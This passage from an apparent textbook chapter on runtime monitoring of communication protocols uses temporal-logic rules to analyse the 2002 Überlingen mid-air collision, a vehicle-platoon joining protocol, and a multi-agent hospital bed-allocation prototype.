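Two aircraft that both climb or both descend may still collide, so their units have to choose opposite directions. They coordinate as follows:

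1. The first unit that considers the other aircraft a threat chooses a direction and sends the other unit a message that rules out the same direction.
2. The other unit chooses the opposite direction for its own advisory.
3. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher radio address reverses its choice.
4. Both units repeat their messages every second while the advisory lasts.

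Let upᵢ and downᵢ be true while unit i advises its crew to climb or descend. Apart from the moment it takes to break a tie, the exchange should satisfy:

G ¬((up₁ ∧ up₂) ∨ (down₁ ∧ down₂))

This is a safety property, and a monitor that receives both advisories can check it at every step.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet, and a single controller in Zurich was handling them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and TCAS data.

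| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both units issue a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The units advise the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts a descent |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's unit advises a faster descent |
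| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit advises a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

As far as the record shows, the two units' exchange conformed to the protocol. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so advising it to descend and the Tupolev to climb meant that neither had to cross the other's altitude. The advisories stayed opposite until the collision. The fire and impact destroyed the Boeing's unit, but the Tupolev's unit had stored the Boeing's advisories as well as its own. The BFU found no evidence of a malfunction in either aircraft.

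The conflicting instructions came from the controller, who was outside this exchange and spoke to the crews by radio. The units did not receive those instructions, and the controller did not receive the advisories because no automatic link sent them to the ground. Either the controller or TCAS alone might have prevented the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

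### Two rules that could not both hold

The Tupolev crew acted against its advisory, but the rules in force in 2002 did not clearly give the advisory priority:

| Text | What it told pilots |
|---|---|
| Technical annex of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory |
| ICAO's operating procedures | Use your best judgement and full authority |
| Tupolev manual, on using TCAS | Manoeuvres against an advisory are prohibited |
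| Tupolev manual, on avoiding collisions | Visual observation and the controller's instructions are the most important tools |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a clearance |

Two of these obligations show the problem when written as formulas. Let told_down be true while a controller's instruction to descend is in force, and advised_up while an advisory to climb is. Ignoring reaction times, the rules are:

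- G(told_down → descending)
- G(advised_up → ¬descending)

Together the two rules imply G ¬(told_down ∧ advised_up), so an instruction to descend and an advisory to climb must never be in force at once. No agent could ensure this, because the controller could not see the advisories and the units could not receive the controller's instructions. Either could create the conflict without any sign of it. At 21:34:56 both conditions held, and from then on the crew could not obey both rules.

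A monitor for the combined rule would have reported a violation at that moment, but the report would not have shown the crew which rule to follow. A model checker could have found the conflict years earlier from a description of the rules, because the conflict requires only that the two messages arrive close together.

The fix is to give one source priority, for example by weakening the first rule to G(told_down ∧ ¬advised_up → descending). Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it. In its guidance, IATA, the airlines' association, now tells pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to notify the controller immediately.

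### What monitors could have caught that night

The controller also had a rule to follow. When a pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier instructions. For aircraft i, this is:

G(reportᵢ → (¬instructᵢ W resumeᵢ))

The controller did not violate this rule, because the Tupolev crew never reported an advisory and the controller gave the Boeing no instruction after its crew reported one. A monitor for the rule would therefore have raised no alarm.

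The rule is weak because it depends on a report of the advisory instead of on the advisory itself. The Boeing crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after it was issued, partly because the copilot was away from his seat and the radio frequency was busy. Both pilots then spoke at once, and part of their message overlapped with a call from another aircraft at the controller's second workstation. Only 13 seconds remained before the collision, and BFU doubted that the controller could still have found an instruction certain to prevent it.

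If an automatic link had sent advisories to the ground, a monitor could have used a stricter rule that forbids contrary instructions as soon as an advisory begins. This rule would have flagged the second instruction at 21:35:03, 29 seconds before the collision, but not the first, which began seven seconds before the advisory. In 2004, the BFU recommended that ICAO develop such a link.

Another monitor could have checked the crew's response. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of an advisory to climb:

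G(advise_climb → F≤5 start_climb)

With access to the flight data, this monitor would have reported a violation at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision. But an alarm in the Tupolev's cockpit might have added little. The unit had already called out "climb, climb", and the copilot pointed this out twice, but the instructor in command relied on the controller.

A different kind of monitor, the short-term conflict alert, detected the danger earlier. It warns air traffic controllers when radar tracks suggest that two aircraft will come too close. The neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe received the alert at 21:33:24. By BFU's calculation, the Zurich controller had to order the descent by 21:33:49 to keep the required distance between the aircraft. This left 25 seconds to pass on the warning, but the Karlsruhe controller could not reach Zurich by telephone because technicians there had switched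 off the main telephone system for maintenance.

Work on the radar system had also disabled Zurich's own visual alert. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The alert in Karlsruhe was correct and early enough, but it did not reach the one person who could act on it in time.

### When one aircraft does not follow its advisory

The Boeing's unit could also observe that the Tupolev was not climbing, because it tracked the other aircraft's altitude. Version 7 of TCAS, which both aircraft carried, could respond to such a situation by reversing both advisories. The Boeing would then have climbed while the Tupolev continued down. A reversal required all of the following:

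- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, and at least four remained before the predicted collision.
- The new directions would produce more separation than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction.

These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust in the system. The BFU found that the conditions were never met. Both aircraft were descending at similar rates, and at 21:35:24 they were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude. The units therefore kept their original directions. They did not coordinate the advisories to climb or descend faster, and the Boeing crew's correct response to "increase descent" reduced the altitude difference further.

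A monitor checking the units against their specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification itself was inadequate for this situation. Engineers already had some evidence of problems with the reversal logic. According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), an earlier project had proposed changing it in 2000, two years before the collision. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a 2004 proposal that responded to weaknesses European researchers had observed when one aircraft does not follow its advisory. Version 7.1 added logic for two aircraft that climb or descend together while only one crew follows its advisory.

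Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old advisory always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. The units had sent it correctly and at the right time, but its wording left the direction of the change unclear, and some pilots did the opposite.

Clearer rules have not ensured that pilots follow TCAS advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found from radar recordings of core European airspace that pilots often did not fly advisories correctly. Some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, published by the controllers' federation IFATCA, cites a EUROCONTROL analysis of 12 months of radar data in which pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

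Analysing flights afterwards can show where crews need training. During a flight, however, TCAS cannot correct a wrong manoeuvre on aircraft whose pilots carry out its advisories by hand.

### Joining a vehicle platoon

In a vehicle platoon, cars or lorries follow a leader at short distances while computers control their speed. A car that wants to join in the middle must wait until another vehicle has made room. In 2017, Kamali, Dennis, McAree, Fisher and Veres published a formal verification of a protocol for this manoeuvre:

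1. The car asks the leader for permission to join at a certain position.
2. The leader tells the vehicle behind that position to open a gap.
3. That vehicle reports that the gap is large enough.
4. The leader sends the car its agreement.
5. The car changes lanes, closes up to the vehicle in front and reports that it has joined.
6. The leader tells the vehicle behind to close the remaining gap.

Let joinᵢ be the event that car i starts to move into the platoon, and agreeᵢ the leader's agreement. As in the stronger version of R1, each attempt should need a new agreement, so that a car that has left the platoon cannot rejoin on its old one:

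G(joinᵢ → Y(¬joinᵢ S agreeᵢ))

Kamali and colleagues model-checked the program that makes a vehicle's decisions and proved, among other things, that a vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to join the platoon. Checking the full programs of a whole platoon would have been too large a task, so they checked the interaction between vehicles on simpler models with clocks. The timing results depend on the durations they assumed for steps such as changing lanes and adjusting a gap.

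The proof covers only vehicles that run the verified program, so a platoon with cars from other manufacturers would still need a runtime monitor. The monitor could check the order of the actual messages and block the lane change if the agreement is missing.

A monitor that checks only the messages would miss a false report in step 3. Suppose a faulty distance sensor measures a gap of 30 metres when the real gap is 10. The vehicle behind reports that there is enough room, the leader agrees, and the car moves in. Every message is in the right order, and every program has acted correctly on the information it had. The joining car could detect the fault by measuring the gap with its own sensor, and this measurement would give the monitor a second source for the proposition that the gap is open.

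The agreement may also become outdated. If a car from outside the platoon enters the gap after step 4, the leader's message is still genuine, but joining is no longer safe. The protocol could require a fresh measurement just before the lane change, or let the leader withdraw its agreement. But a withdrawal could arrive too late, as in the revoked repair approval example, so the joining car should check the gap itself.

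### Allocating hospital beds

The third case is a prototype that helps hospital staff assign patients to beds. *RV4JaCa* connects an RML monitor to JaCaMo, a framework for programming teams of agents. A human operator talks to a chatbot, which passes requests to an Assistant agent. The Assistant can consult a Validator, which checks a proposed allocation, and an Optimiser, which suggests a better one.

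A program called a sniffer copies every message between the agents. Another component sends the monitor each message's identifier, type, sender, receiver and content, and whether it is a reply. If the monitor finds a violation, a separate Monitor agent can warn the agents involved, but the system does not hold messages back.

The first protocol requires the operator to finish one topic before starting another. When the operator asks for a validation and the Assistant returns a result, the operator has to decide what to do with it. The permitted replies include accepting the allocation, declining it and asking for an optimised one. Counting only messages between the operator and the Assistant, the rule is:

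G(result → X decision)

If the operator asks about another patient before the decision about the first patient's bed is complete, the monitor reports a violation, and the Assistant can return to that decision. Without this check, the operator might wrongly assume that the system had already assigned the first patient to a bed.

After a request for validation, the published rule allows either a result followed by a decision, or "any other answer", which ends the exchange. But the pattern for "any other answer" also matches an answer that contains a result. If the monitor accepts any trace that fits either option, the operator can ignore a result and request another validation without violating the rule. To prevent this, either the monitor has to try the result-and-decision option first, or the pattern for "any other answer" has to exclude answers that contain a result.

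The second protocol requires that an agent answer a question before it sends anything else. For any two agents a and b, the rule is:

G(∀a, b: question(a, b). X answer(b, a))

In words, if a asks b a question, the next message must be b's answer to a. This is too strict for a team in which one agent has to consult another. Suppose the monitor receives these messages in the bed system:

| Message | Verdict of the published rule |
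|---|---|
| Operator asks the Assistant to validate an allocation | allowed |
| Assistant asks the Validator to check it | violated |
| Validator answers the Assistant | violated |
| Assistant answers the operator | violated |

No agent has done anything wrong here. *RV4JaCa* itself describes such exchanges between the Assistant, the Validator and the Optimiser as part of handling the request. The rule suits simple conversations between two agents, but a monitor that applies it to all the system's messages would raise false alarms during normal work. One alternative is to forbid a from asking b another question until b has answered the first:

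G(question(a, b) → X(¬question(a, b) W answer(b, a)))

This version allows the consultation with the Validator. Like R2 without a deadline, it does not detect an Assistant that never answers.

Even a correct rule about message order does not catch the most direct risk to patients, which is that the system misunderstands the operator. Dialogflow, a language service, classifies what the operator types or says. If it mistakes "don't allocate these patients" for an acceptance, the monitor receives a valid decision after a valid result and reports no violation. The patients may then get beds that the operator had rejected. The system could reduce this risk by repeating the decision in plain words and asking the operator to confirm it before changing the database. Checking the order of messages also cannot show whether a bed suits a patient's medical needs.

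*RV4JaCa* explains which messages would violate the two protocols, but it reports no logged violations, error rates or effects on patients. It is a case study in connecting a monitor to a team of agents and provides no evidence about how such a monitor performs in a working hospital.

### Order, content or protocol

The main communication problem behind the Überlingen collision was that the protocol did not settle what a crew should do when its collision-avoidance unit and the controller gave conflicting instructions. The units exchanged their messages correctly, and the controller's instructions broke no rule about reported advisories. The controller did, however, tell the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. Late instructions, missing staff and disabled equipment also contributed, and a better rule would not have removed those problems.

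The platoon and the hospital system offer no comparable accident, so their rows in the table describe possible faults:

| Case | Order of messages | Content of messages | Protocol itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | The TCAS exchange conformed | The controller gave the wrong direction for the Boeing | No clear priority between controller and advisory, and reversal conditions that were too narrow |
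| Vehicle platoon | A car joins before the leader agrees | A vehicle reports a gap that is too small | An agreement remains valid after another car has entered the gap |
| Hospital beds | The operator changes the topic before deciding | The chatbot mistakes a refusal for an acceptance | A rule about answers forbids necessary consultation |
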